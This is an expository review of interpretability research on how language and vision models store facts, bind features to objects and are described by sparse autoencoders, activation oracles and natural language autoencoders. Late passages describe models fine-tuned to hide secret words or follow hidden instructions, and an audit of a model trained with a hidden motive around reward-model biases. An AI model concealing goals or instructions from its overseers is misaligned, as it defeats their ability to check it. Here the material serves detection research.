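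Their check of individual facts found two problems with the dataset that also affect the earlier studies. First, all the studies scored only the first token of the object. When asked where people had studied, the model answered "University" for 54 of 91, so a map could often agree with it without distinguishing one university from another. Second, the subject is not always the intended person. For the actor Barry Sobel, the readout's top five words included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi. A vector at a surname can evidently hold facts about someone else with that surname, which makes it harder to call the vector a representation of an individual.

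### The reversal curse

A program that stores (Paris, capital of, France) as a triple can look it up by Paris or by France. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models can do the same with facts they learn in training. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, writing each fact in 30 ways but always keeping the name and description in the same order. For some facts, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When a new question gave the description, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time, but when the question gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time.

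For facts with the name first, accuracy was 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. In reverse, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training data. Larger models did no better, and neither did models trained on other facts in both orders.

The effect was weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given one of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. Models can give A from B when the prompt states "A is B", so the failure isn't due to a lack of logical ability.

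These results fit much better with a list of attributes attached to each subject than with one stored tuple that the model can read from either end. The linear maps also suggest such a list. Berglund and colleagues sketch how training could produce it. Learning to predict B after A may add information about B to the model's representation of A, but that step does not reward adding information about A to the representation of B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also points to the one-way training signal.

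However, a model's failure to recall a fact in one direction does not show that it hasn't stored the pair, because it might store the pair in a form that it can search in only one direction. A printed phone book, for example, contains every pair of name and number, but it is hard to find a name from a number alone.

The reversal curse also depends on how the model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on one reversal task where Llama scored 0%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that training models on each text forwards and backwards, with names kept whole, greatly improved their performance on reversal.

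Ordinary left-to-right training can also succeed without any reversed facts. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob", and added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". The training data did not include the reversed fact that Bob's wife is Alice, but the model then answered about half of such questions correctly, compared with almost none before. The result was fragile, with accuracy falling from close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers to 10% when they were three tokens long. The model also sometimes answered that Bob's wife is Bob.

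The effect of name length fits a proposal in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) that the model doesn't connect an entity as a subject with the same entity as an object. It recognises "Bob" in a question in its lower layers but produces "Bob" as an answer in its upper layers, and training may leave the two representations unrelated. Transformers trained on invented facts learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction when every entity had a single vector of its own, but their accuracy on reversal was 0% when each entity had a two-token name, like a first name and a surname. If the proposal is right, the failure concerns how the model represents individuals as much as how it represents relations, because a model with no single representation of Bob can't store one fact about him that it can use whether he is the subject or the object.

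A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions might still store it as two facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied models that had learned to reverse facts of the form "A is B" by predicting masked words. If training never required the model to predict A, accuracy on the reverse question fell to 0%. They also compared the model's internal states just before it completed the forward and reverse statements. The two states were far apart, and a linear probe given the difference between two states couldn't reliably tell whether they came from the same fact or from two separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues interpret this as evidence of two separate entries. But the model is about to produce B in one state and A in the other, so the states would probably differ even if both answers came from a single record.

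### Tracing a fact to a layer

Many researchers have also asked where in a network a fact is. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing. It uses three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
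2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the word vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer.

The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised it by 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

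Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a vector for the subject and add what the model has learned about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. To test this, they changed the weights with a method called ROME. It treats one matrix W of an MLP (not the W of the relation maps) as a memory that returns a value v for each key k, so that Wk = v. The key comes from the subject, and the researchers search for a value v* that makes the model output the new object. The new matrix is

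W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where k* is the subject's key, C records which keys are common in ordinary text, and Λ is proportional to v* − Wk*, the change needed. In the simplest case, C is the identity and the keys are (1, 0) for the Space Needle and (0, 1) for the Eiffel Tower. The edit then changes only the first column of W, so the Eiffel Tower keeps its old value. On a set of 10,000 question-answering edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

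*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing effects barely predict how well an edit works at a given layer, although tracing and editing had seemed to confirm each other. For 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, the paper measured the tracing effect and the success of ROME edits at each layer. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers with the largest effects. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

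Those correlations are limited because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The high scores are a bigger problem for a claim about location, because if an edit at layer 1 or layer 25 works about as well as one at layer 6, success at layer 6 is not evidence that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact. Tracing results were related to success for only one of these, which was designed to resemble tracing, and even there the choice of layer was a much better predictor.

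The success of edits across the middle MLP layers is consistent with Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any of those layers could store a given fact equally well, but it undermines the inference from "we changed the fact here" to "the fact was here". An edited layer can add enough of "Paris" to the residual stream to outweigh "Seattle" while the old association stays intact elsewhere. Similarly, restoring an activation shows that information sufficient to recover the answer passes through that point, but the weights that supplied it may be in several earlier layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a non-transformer network, also notes that the best places to edit may not be the ones that tracing identifies.

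ROME's key depends only on the subject, and its value combines the relation with the new object, so the edit attaches something like "is in Paris" to the Space Needle. It adds nothing under a key for Paris, so it doesn't insert a triple in the way a database would. Berglund and colleagues cite the one-way effect of such edits as further evidence for the reversal curse. To show that a network stores a triple in one place, researchers would have to disable that place and find that the model loses the fact in every phrasing, whether prompted with the Space Needle or with Seattle, but keeps its other facts about both.

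## Objects in vision models

A photograph doesn't come divided into objects, whereas a sentence about Ann and Pete already separates them by name. A vision transformer cuts the picture into a grid of small square patches and keeps one vector for each, much as a language model does for each token. A car may cover a hundred patches, and nothing in the input marks them as one object.

To represent a car as an object, a network would have to group the car's image patches, keep them apart from those of a similar car parked next to it, and attach properties such as "red" to the right car. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, illustrate the last requirement with a picture of a red square and a blue circle, which has the same features (red, blue, square and circle) as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the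 Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, describe this as a general problem that arises whenever a network has to assign a shared set of features to several things. They argue that ordinary networks lack a way to group features flexibly for each new input.

### Places built in for objects

One response is to design the grouping into the network. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced a module with a small set of vectors called slots, each of which can take any object. In the version that *MetaSlot* (2025) summarises, the slots start with random values and go through several rounds of attention. In each round, location i in the image divides its attention among the slots:

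A_ij = exp(k_i · q_j / √D) / Σ_m exp(k_i · q_m / √D)

where k_i comes from the features at location i, q_j comes from slot j, and D is the length of these vectors. The weights for one location add up to 1, so a patch that gives 0.9 to one slot has only 0.1 left for all the others. Each slot then updates itself with a weighted average of the features it received. Training usually rewards the network for reconstructing the image, or features of it, from the slots.

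Finding a car in one slot of a vision model is only weak evidence that the network divides the scene into objects, because the designers built in the slots and chose how many to use. Moon, Seong and Heo (2026), in *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum*, explain that reconstruction generally improves with more slots, so training pushes the network to use all of them, even if two end up sharing one car. With too few slots, a single slot mixes neighbouring objects with the background. They therefore start training with two slots and add more where reconstruction is worst. This improved the match between slots and true object outlines by 6.8 points on YouTube videos and 8.3 on synthetic ones. *When Slots Compete* (2026) merges slots that overlap. With both methods, what counts as one object depends partly on how the researchers manage the slots.

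### A probe for pairs of patches

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, asked whether networks without slots learn to group patches anyway. Their probe receives the vectors x and y of two patches from the same photograph and predicts whether the patches belong to the same object. The photographs come from ADE20K, a dataset in which people have outlined the objects. They compared several forms of probe:

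| Probe | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear | w·x + w·y + b |
| Diagonal quadratic | Σ_i w_i x_i y_i + b |
| Full quadratic | xᵀWy + b |
| Class or identity | p·q, where p and q are the probabilities of each class (or each object) that a classifier assigns to the two patches |

The full quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onwards, and Li and colleagues conclude that the network encodes the relation quadratically. The linear probe's poor score doesn't support that conclusion, because no weighted sum can express sameness, which is also why the linear probe for black and white discs did badly in Othello. The quadratic probe's lead over the class and identity probes is more informative, because those probes can express sameness.

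Accuracy depended strongly on how the network was trained. These are the results for the large version of each network:

| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None: always answer "different" | 72.6% |
| MAE: fill in the pixels of hidden patches | 76.3% |
| CLIP: match images with captions | 82.9% |
| Supervised: name the main object | 84.2% |
| DINOv2: give different crops of an image similar vectors | 90.2% |

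The probe on DINOv2 avoids about 64% of the errors made by always answering "different". The probe on MAE is slightly less accurate than a simple cut-off on the distance between two patches' embeddings, which was right 77.2% of the time. All these networks are vision transformers, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the signal.

Two patches of one car also tend to look alike, so the probe might detect only shared texture. As a control, Li and colleagues predicted whether two patches belonged to the same object from the similarity of their vectors or from the attention weights, fitting only a threshold. The quadratic probe beat these baselines too.

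They also made a test picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In early layers of DINOv2, the probe grouped patches that looked alike. In the middle layers it mostly separated the individual cars, and in the last layers it grouped all the red cars together.

The middle layers may separate the cars by location. Li and colleagues prove that attention can distinguish identical patches only by their positions. They also found that a patch's coordinates become harder to decode at about the depth where the network stops separating the cars. In a still picture, "the car on the left" and "this car" refer to the same patches, so the probe's results can't show which of the two the network represents.

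### Removing the signal

Li and colleagues tested whether the signal matters by using the probe's matrix to isolate a "binding" part of each patch's vector at layer 18 of DINOv2. They shuffled these parts among the patches of an image, then trained new classifiers to outline things in the image. The first two columns of scores give the average overlap between the classifiers' outlines and the true ones.

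| Edit | Outlining classes | Outlining individual objects | DINO training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| Half of the patches shuffled | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
| All shuffled | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |
| Binding part replaced by the object's true average | 43.6% | 37.0% | not measured |

Shuffling hurt the outlining of individual objects more than the outlining of classes (a relative drop of 20% compared with 11%), as one would expect if the signal concerns individual objects. The rise in the loss is better evidence that the network itself uses the signal, because the outlining scores come from classifiers that the researchers added. But the researchers did not shuffle a different, equally large part of the vectors for comparison, and the part they shuffled may also contain information about position or class. The last row is weak support because the edit writes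 the correct grouping into the vectors. Li and colleagues say that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

### Distance and look-alikes

A re-test in October 2026 found that the accuracy figure conceals a good deal. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, applied the same kind of probe to DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. The probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects that cover two to four patches, but only 61.6% on those that cover 64 or more. The decline follows the distance d between the two patches:

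P(same | d) ≈ a·e^(−d/λ) + c

On photographs from a second dataset, COCO, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart, with λ ≈ 5.5 patches and a floor c of about 0.43. CLIP showed a similar decline, but MAE had almost no signal to begin with.

Singal attributes the decline to the network because three kinds of probe all showed it. However, all three learned from pairs that were not matched for distance. Nearby patches are more likely to belong to the same object, so any probe that can read positions from the vectors could learn to predict "same object" more often for close pairs. Training a probe on same-object and different-object pairs at equal distances would show how much of the decline comes from the network.

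Singal's other main result did hold when pairs were matched for distance. The probe wrongly joined two objects of the same class, such as two chairs, about 13 percentage points more often than two objects of different classes. With a plain similarity threshold, the gap was only 5 to 6 points. The probe therefore relies partly on information about an object's class, which doesn't identify the individual object.

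### Attaching colour to shape

A network could group patches perfectly and still lose track of which group is red. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure this separately. Let F record which features are present in a picture, O which combinations of them are present, and Z the network's representation. The binding information is

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

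the information in Z about the combinations, minus its information about the features. Suppose a picture shows either a red square and a blue circle or the reverse, with equal probability. F is the same in both cases, so a representation that only lists features scores 0 bits, and one that distinguishes the pictures scores 1.

DINOv2 was tested on pictures of 18 objects in various colours and shapes, and each probe's loss was used to estimate how much binding information it recovered. A linear probe recovered 0.8% of the possible information from the single vector that summarises the whole image, while a quadratic probe recovered 37.9% and a deep network 42.4%. A probe that could attend to all the image patches recovered 94.1%.

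The 94.1% is weaker evidence that the network combines features than the result for the summary vector. A patch on the red square already contains red pixels and perhaps a corner, and the probe learns which patches to use, whereas the network has to fit all 18 objects into the one summary vector. Some of this code can also be reused across combinations of colour and shape. When Huang and colleagues built the quadratic probe from one part per colour and one per shape, instead of a separate probe for each combination, the share of errors it avoided fell only from 63.0% to 57.7%. They caution that their probes measure what can be decoded, not what the network uses.

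### Errors in crowded scenes

Vision-language models pass the patch vectors from an image encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. They often assign features to the wrong object in crowded scenes. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane et al., 2024) found that descriptions get steadily worse as more of the objects share features, and attributed this to difficulty binding features to objects. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell et al., 2026) looked for the cause inside the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL. When the model searched for a green T, the attention it gave to wrong objects went mainly to those that shared one feature with the target, such as a green L or a red T. Training models to write down the coordinates of each object in turn eliminated binding errors on the paper's tasks.

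Low image resolution could explain some errors of this kind. Huang and colleagues found that a version of CLIP that takes images 336 pixels across retained 56.4% of the binding information in a set of coloured shapes, compared with 47.7% for the 224-pixel version.

### Positions as indices

When these models answer correctly, they seem to rely on the objects' positions. Assouel and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL a picture of, say, a red square and a blue circle, with the caption "This is an image with a red square and a", which should continue with "blue". They then patched in the output of some attention heads from a run on a picture with the two objects' positions swapped. The right answer in that run is also "blue", so patching heads that carried only the answer would not have changed the model's output. But patching certain heads in layers 18–21 pushed the model towards "red". These heads apparently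 carry the position of the object to be described, and later heads retrieve whatever is at that position.

In a second experiment, the researchers estimated the average difference in keys between two positions. Keys are the vectors that attention compares when it selects a patch. When the researchers added this difference to one object's keys and subtracted it from the other's, the model output the other object's colour, with a success score of 93% to 99% in the layers that retrieve features. The edit is closely modelled on the swapping of binding tags in text.

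Assouel and colleagues also link binding errors to these indices. With 16 objects in a grid, the model named the missing one correctly 79% of the time when the objects had varied features and 59% when they shared many. Replacing the state at the last token with an average from the varied pictures raised accuracy on the similar objects from 59% to 70%. The average came from pictures with the target in the same position, so the edit also supplies the target's position. The result is therefore good evidence that the model can use a clearly encoded position, but weaker evidence that poorly encoded positions caused the original errors.

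Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, reproduced the two stages, position first and then features, in five models. They traced the position signal mainly to the image encoder, where it spreads into the background in strips. Swapping the patches of the left and right squares reliably changed the answer only when the strips around them were swapped too. When the researchers removed the encoder's signal, the language model formed a weaker one on the object's patches. The main position signal therefore belongs to a region of the picture that contains the object, not just to the object.

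Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, found position vectors on the words that name objects in the question. In the median of 11 models, changing these vectors reversed the model's answer about 64% of the time, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same size. In LLaVA, edits to an object's height in the picture also changed answers about its depth, so the vectors seem to record the object's place in the flat image rather than in the three-dimensional scene.

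### Following one object

An index for a place can identify an object only while the object doesn't move. The same-object probe has a similar limit, because both patches come from one image. It would be evidence that the network recognises an individual object across views only if it also worked across two photographs of a street with identical cars, taken from different angles.

Video provides a more direct test. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) studied V-JEPA 2, which has a video encoder and a predictor that fills in the encoder's vectors for hidden regions. They rendered a ball moving across the screen and hid the strip along its path. They then compared the predictor's vectors for the strip with the encoder's vectors for two videos, one in which the ball continues and one in which it vanishes. In the ViT-H version of the model, the prediction was closer to "continues"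 in 92% of scenes at first and in none 0.27 seconds later. The model did better with a stationary ball, averaging 41%.

The prediction still contained a trace of the moving ball, but it was too weak to change the result of the comparison. ViT-H retained the ball for 1.1 seconds when the researchers also hid 90% of the remaining picture, as in its original training. In scenes where a box closes over the ball, a probe could still decode the box's contents from the encoder 3.5 seconds later, but the same probe found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes after half a second. Again, information that a probe can read from one part of a model may have little effect on what another part computes.

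This test uses a single ball, so even a perfect score would show only that the model expects a ball, not that it tracks a particular one. With slot models, researchers can at least test for tracking by checking whether an object has the same slot when it reappears. *iSEE* (2026) ran this check on videos in which, for example, a cone covers an object and carries it away. With a fixed camera, every earlier model in the comparison except one trained with labels lost the object's slot much more often once the object had been hidden for over a second.

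*Ask About the Right Moment* (2026) tests whether video-language models can track one object among look-alikes, such as the cup hiding a ball while several cups are shuffled. None of the open models it evaluated could follow the right cup, though some closed models could. Its solution is to ask the model which cup matters at a moment when the video shows it, then have a separate tracking program follow that cup. The combined system can track one cup among several, but the tracker stores the record of which cup it is, outside the language model's activations.

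## Features named after things, and activations translated into text

Most of the experiments so far started with a guess about what a network represents, such as a board square or a binding tag, and then tested it. Other methods start with an activation and describe it. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation as a short list of units, which researchers then name, and newer tools translate it into English sentences. These names and sentences refer to things like bridges and people, but showing that the network represents them as objects requires further evidence.

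### Rewriting an activation as a few features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It usually has many more units, called features, than the activation has entries. For an activation x, it computes

f_i = max(0, w_i · x + a_i)

x̂ = c + Σ_i f_i d_i

where f_i is how active feature i is, d_i is that feature's direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training sets w_i, a_i, c and d_i to make the following as small as possible on average:

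‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero for any given input. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, or 2 times the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 2.8λ with two features and 2λ with one, so training favours the single feature. The list of active features therefore depends partly on a preference for short lists that researchers build into the method.

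Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that were active at least once.

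A person or a language model labels a feature after looking at the texts on which it is most active.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature from this work is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 of the feature's activations for how well the text matched the label. The texts with strong activations all matched closely. The feature was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Anthropic reports that it was active on discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and that Claude's responses began to focus on the bridge when researchers amplified the feature.

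The feature also activates more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions. The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature is irrelevant to the bridge most of the time it is active, so naming it after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. If the name covers only the strong activations, it doesn't explain what the weak ones contribute to the rest of the network, which also receives them.

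The feature might stand for one particular bridge, for a kind of thing (such as famous bridges), or for a topic (such as the sights of San Francisco). It responds to pictures and to text in several languages, which is good evidence that it doesn't just detect the English name. This evidence doesn't distinguish the bridge from the topic, because a photograph of the bridge is also a photograph of a San Francisco sight. When the feature was amplified, the model's responses turned to this bridge in particular. That is some evidence against a kind, but a strongly active topic could have the same effect.

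One of the printed examples with the strongest activations suggests a better test. It seems to describe a different bridge, which people often compare to the Golden Gate because of its colour, and the next sentence begins "It was built by the". A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge itself should be weak at "It", which refers to the other bridge, while a feature for the topic could stay active. The reverse test would describe the Golden Gate Bridge without naming it or San Francisco, then use "it" several sentences later, where a feature for the bridge itself should be active.

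A harder case is a story in which a small town builds a replica and also calls it the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature that represents the individual bridge should distinguish the original from the replica even when the sentences about them are nearly the same. Researchers could then swap the features that distinguish the two bridges and check whether the model's answers about their locations also swap.

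Even if the feature passed all these tests, it would be a permanent unit for something famous. An autoencoder can't have learned a unit for the particular Ann in a text someone wrote this morning. To represent her, the model needs something temporary that it can assign to anyone, like the binding tags.

### Whether the model knows an entity

Some features indicate whether a model can recall facts about an entity, rather than which entity it is. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to find directions of this kind for entities such as athletes and films. They found the directions in a base model, before it was trained as a chat assistant, but changing them affected whether the chat version refused to answer. The directions also disrupted the attention heads that usually carry an entity's attributes to the final token.

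This is better evidence about use than a label and a list of examples, because the intervention changes a behaviour that the interpretation predicts. It supports saying that the network represents a property many entities share, roughly "known to this model". Two known athletes would both have this property, so it doesn't identify an individual.

The property could also belong to the name rather than the person. The readout that confused the actor Barry Sobel with a rabbi called Sobel shows that a name can bring in facts about somebody else. One way to test this is with a text about an unknown plumber who shares a famous athlete's name. If the "known" direction stays active after the text makes clear that he is a plumber, it is responding to the name.

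### Features from untrained networks

Researchers usually score a label by how well it predicts where the feature will be active in other texts, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores don't separate trained transformers from transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. A high score therefore may not show that the network has learned the concept on the label. The 2025 paper's original title was *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The new title attributes the problem to the scoring, which seems the more useful conclusion.

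Even in an untrained transformer, each word starts as its own vector, and the random layers may change this vector without losing the information that identifies the word. An autoencoder could then find a feature that is active only on the word "bridge". The label "bridge" would be correct and would predict the feature's activity well, but it would describe the input, not anything the network had learned. A probe that reads a word's identity has the same problem.

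The result weakens the case for the Golden Gate feature much less, because that case doesn't rest on such scores alone. There is no reason to expect a photograph and a Greek sentence about the same bridge to activate the same feature in a network with random weights. An untrained model also has no sensible responses that amplifying the feature could turn towards the bridge, although untrained networks can be a problem for some causal tests too. The objection is serious for the millions of features that have only a label and a score, and an untrained network is a necessary control for them.

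Researchers may not need autoencoders to find readable units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He calls the general claim a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could name parts of the network itself, but a list of active neurons would have the same gap as a list of active features.

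### A list does not group its items

If a single activation has to summarise the whole text "The Golden Gate Bridge is red and the Brooklyn Bridge is grey", its active features might be "Golden Gate Bridge", "Brooklyn Bridge", "red" and "grey". The false version with the two colours exchanged might have the same active features. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of these features, so it loses the pairing of colours with bridges, as happened with the vectors for Ann, Pete, pie and jam. In Chalmers's terms, the reconstruction gives concepts without the propositions they form.

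An autoencoder could avoid this with features for combinations, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is red", but giving every combination its own feature would soon require more than 34 million features.

Separate lists for each token can contain more information about the pairing. The list at "Ann" might contain a feature for "first entity", and the list at "pie" might contain one for "first food". Researchers could then recover the pairing by comparing the lists, but only if they assumed that the model matches first with first. They would have to test this additional hypothesis with swaps like those that Feng and Steinhardt made with binding tags.

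The pairing could also be missing from the lists. An autoencoder that explains 65% of the variance leaves out the other 35%. Its training gives no priority to binding tags, so it can omit a tag that makes little difference to the error, even if the model's answers depend on that tag.

### Asking questions about activations

Tools that describe activations in sentences seem to solve this problem, because a sentence can specify which bridge is red. Early versions appeared in 2024. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt and has the same model continue the text, with no extra training. LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations, using data from conversations in which a hidden instruction, such as "act like a pirate", determines the right answers.

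Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models of this kind on more varied tasks. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with some additional training. Its prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question. After an early layer, the oracle's vector h at each placeholder becomes

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the activation to be read. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it. If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 2), the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9).

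The training set had about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about a hidden instruction, as in LatentQA.
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive.
- Requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that others had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In one game, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle had to name the word using activations from a conversation that didn't reveal it. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On another task, where models followed a hidden instruction in coded text, the figures were 59% and 52%. The researchers wrote two questions for each task and used the one that did better on separate validation prompts.

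Free-form answers are harder to score than a secret word. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of oracles for the model Qwen3 on safety tasks, where about half the answers were too generic to check. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) also found that rewording a question can change the accuracy of their own oracles by about ten percentage points.

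An oracle could correctly answer "pie" to "What does Ann love?" without having found a tuple in the activations. The question already contains Ann and loving and gives their roles, so the oracle has to supply only one item. It might also recover the words "Ann loves pie" from the activations, since its training includes predicting earlier tokens, and then infer who loves what from those words. Powerful probes have long raised the same worry, but it is more pressing here because an oracle is an entire language model that can already interpret English.

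### Whose knowledge a description contains

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested whether the descriptions depend on the activations. If a task requires information from inside the model under study, a second model given only the input text should do worse than one given the activations. On some of the tasks researchers had used to evaluate these methods, the descriptions gave no information beyond what the second model could get from the text. Success on those tasks is therefore not evidence about the internal state of the model under study.

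A describer can also add facts from its own training. If an activation contains only "Australia" and a researcher asks for the capital, the describer can answer "Canberra" from its own weights, and the answer looks like a fact stored in the other model. The 2025 study therefore also tested describers from a different model family, using Ministral to describe Llama 3's activations. If the two models have learned different facts, that would help show where an answer came from, but the results suggest that this approach needs more work.

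The secret-word game largely avoids both problems. The word isn't in the input, and the oracle can't have learned the fine-tuned models' secrets during training because it never received their activations then. Its 21% score, with no fixed list of options, is therefore fairly good evidence that some information comes from the activations. But this evidence concerns only a single word, rather than a relation between several.

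### Descriptions that must reproduce the activation

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, don't need a question. They consist of two language models. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word's vector and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only z and has to produce h. Both models train to reduce the average of

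‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. English takes the place of the autoencoder's list of features.

The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the autoencoder's average error to the average error of always guessing the mean activation. If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the autoencoder gives 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8.

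The verbaliser wrote nonsense when the two models began as plain copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both first on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to read a text and imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of it. This stage alone reached a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the style of the summaries persisted. So the descriptions got their form from another model's guesses about what an activation contains, and later training only had to make that form more useful for reconstruction.

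A description can raise its score by quoting the input, so a high score doesn't mean that it interprets anything. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied a version that reads activations from 12 consecutive positions. Its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system, so much of the score can come from knowing the words.

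The descriptions also contain false claims about the text, and claims about its theme are right more often than claims about details. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records might name a source that the passage never mentions. Errors in details are a particular problem for structural claims, because a tuple is made of details. A description can be right that a text is about people and food but wrong about who loves what. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

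The study's audit of a model with a hidden motive again raises the question of whose knowledge a description contains. The model was trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score an AI's answers during training. Some descriptions of its activations named the Oxford study, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had built the verbaliser from the same model, so the name could have come from the verbaliser's weights. One result counts against this explanation. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, so the descriptions depend on the activations the verbaliser receives. A cleaner control would use a verbaliser built from the original model, which never trained on the invented documents. This should be practical, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*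 (2026) reports that these autoencoders transfer to lightly fine-tuned versions of a model with little loss.

### Subjects and predicates

English requires a full sentence to have a subject and a predicate, so a verbaliser would write "Ann loves pie" whether the activation held a bound tuple, three unbound features, or something with no parts that correspond to the words. The form of the sentence is therefore not evidence about the form of the activation.

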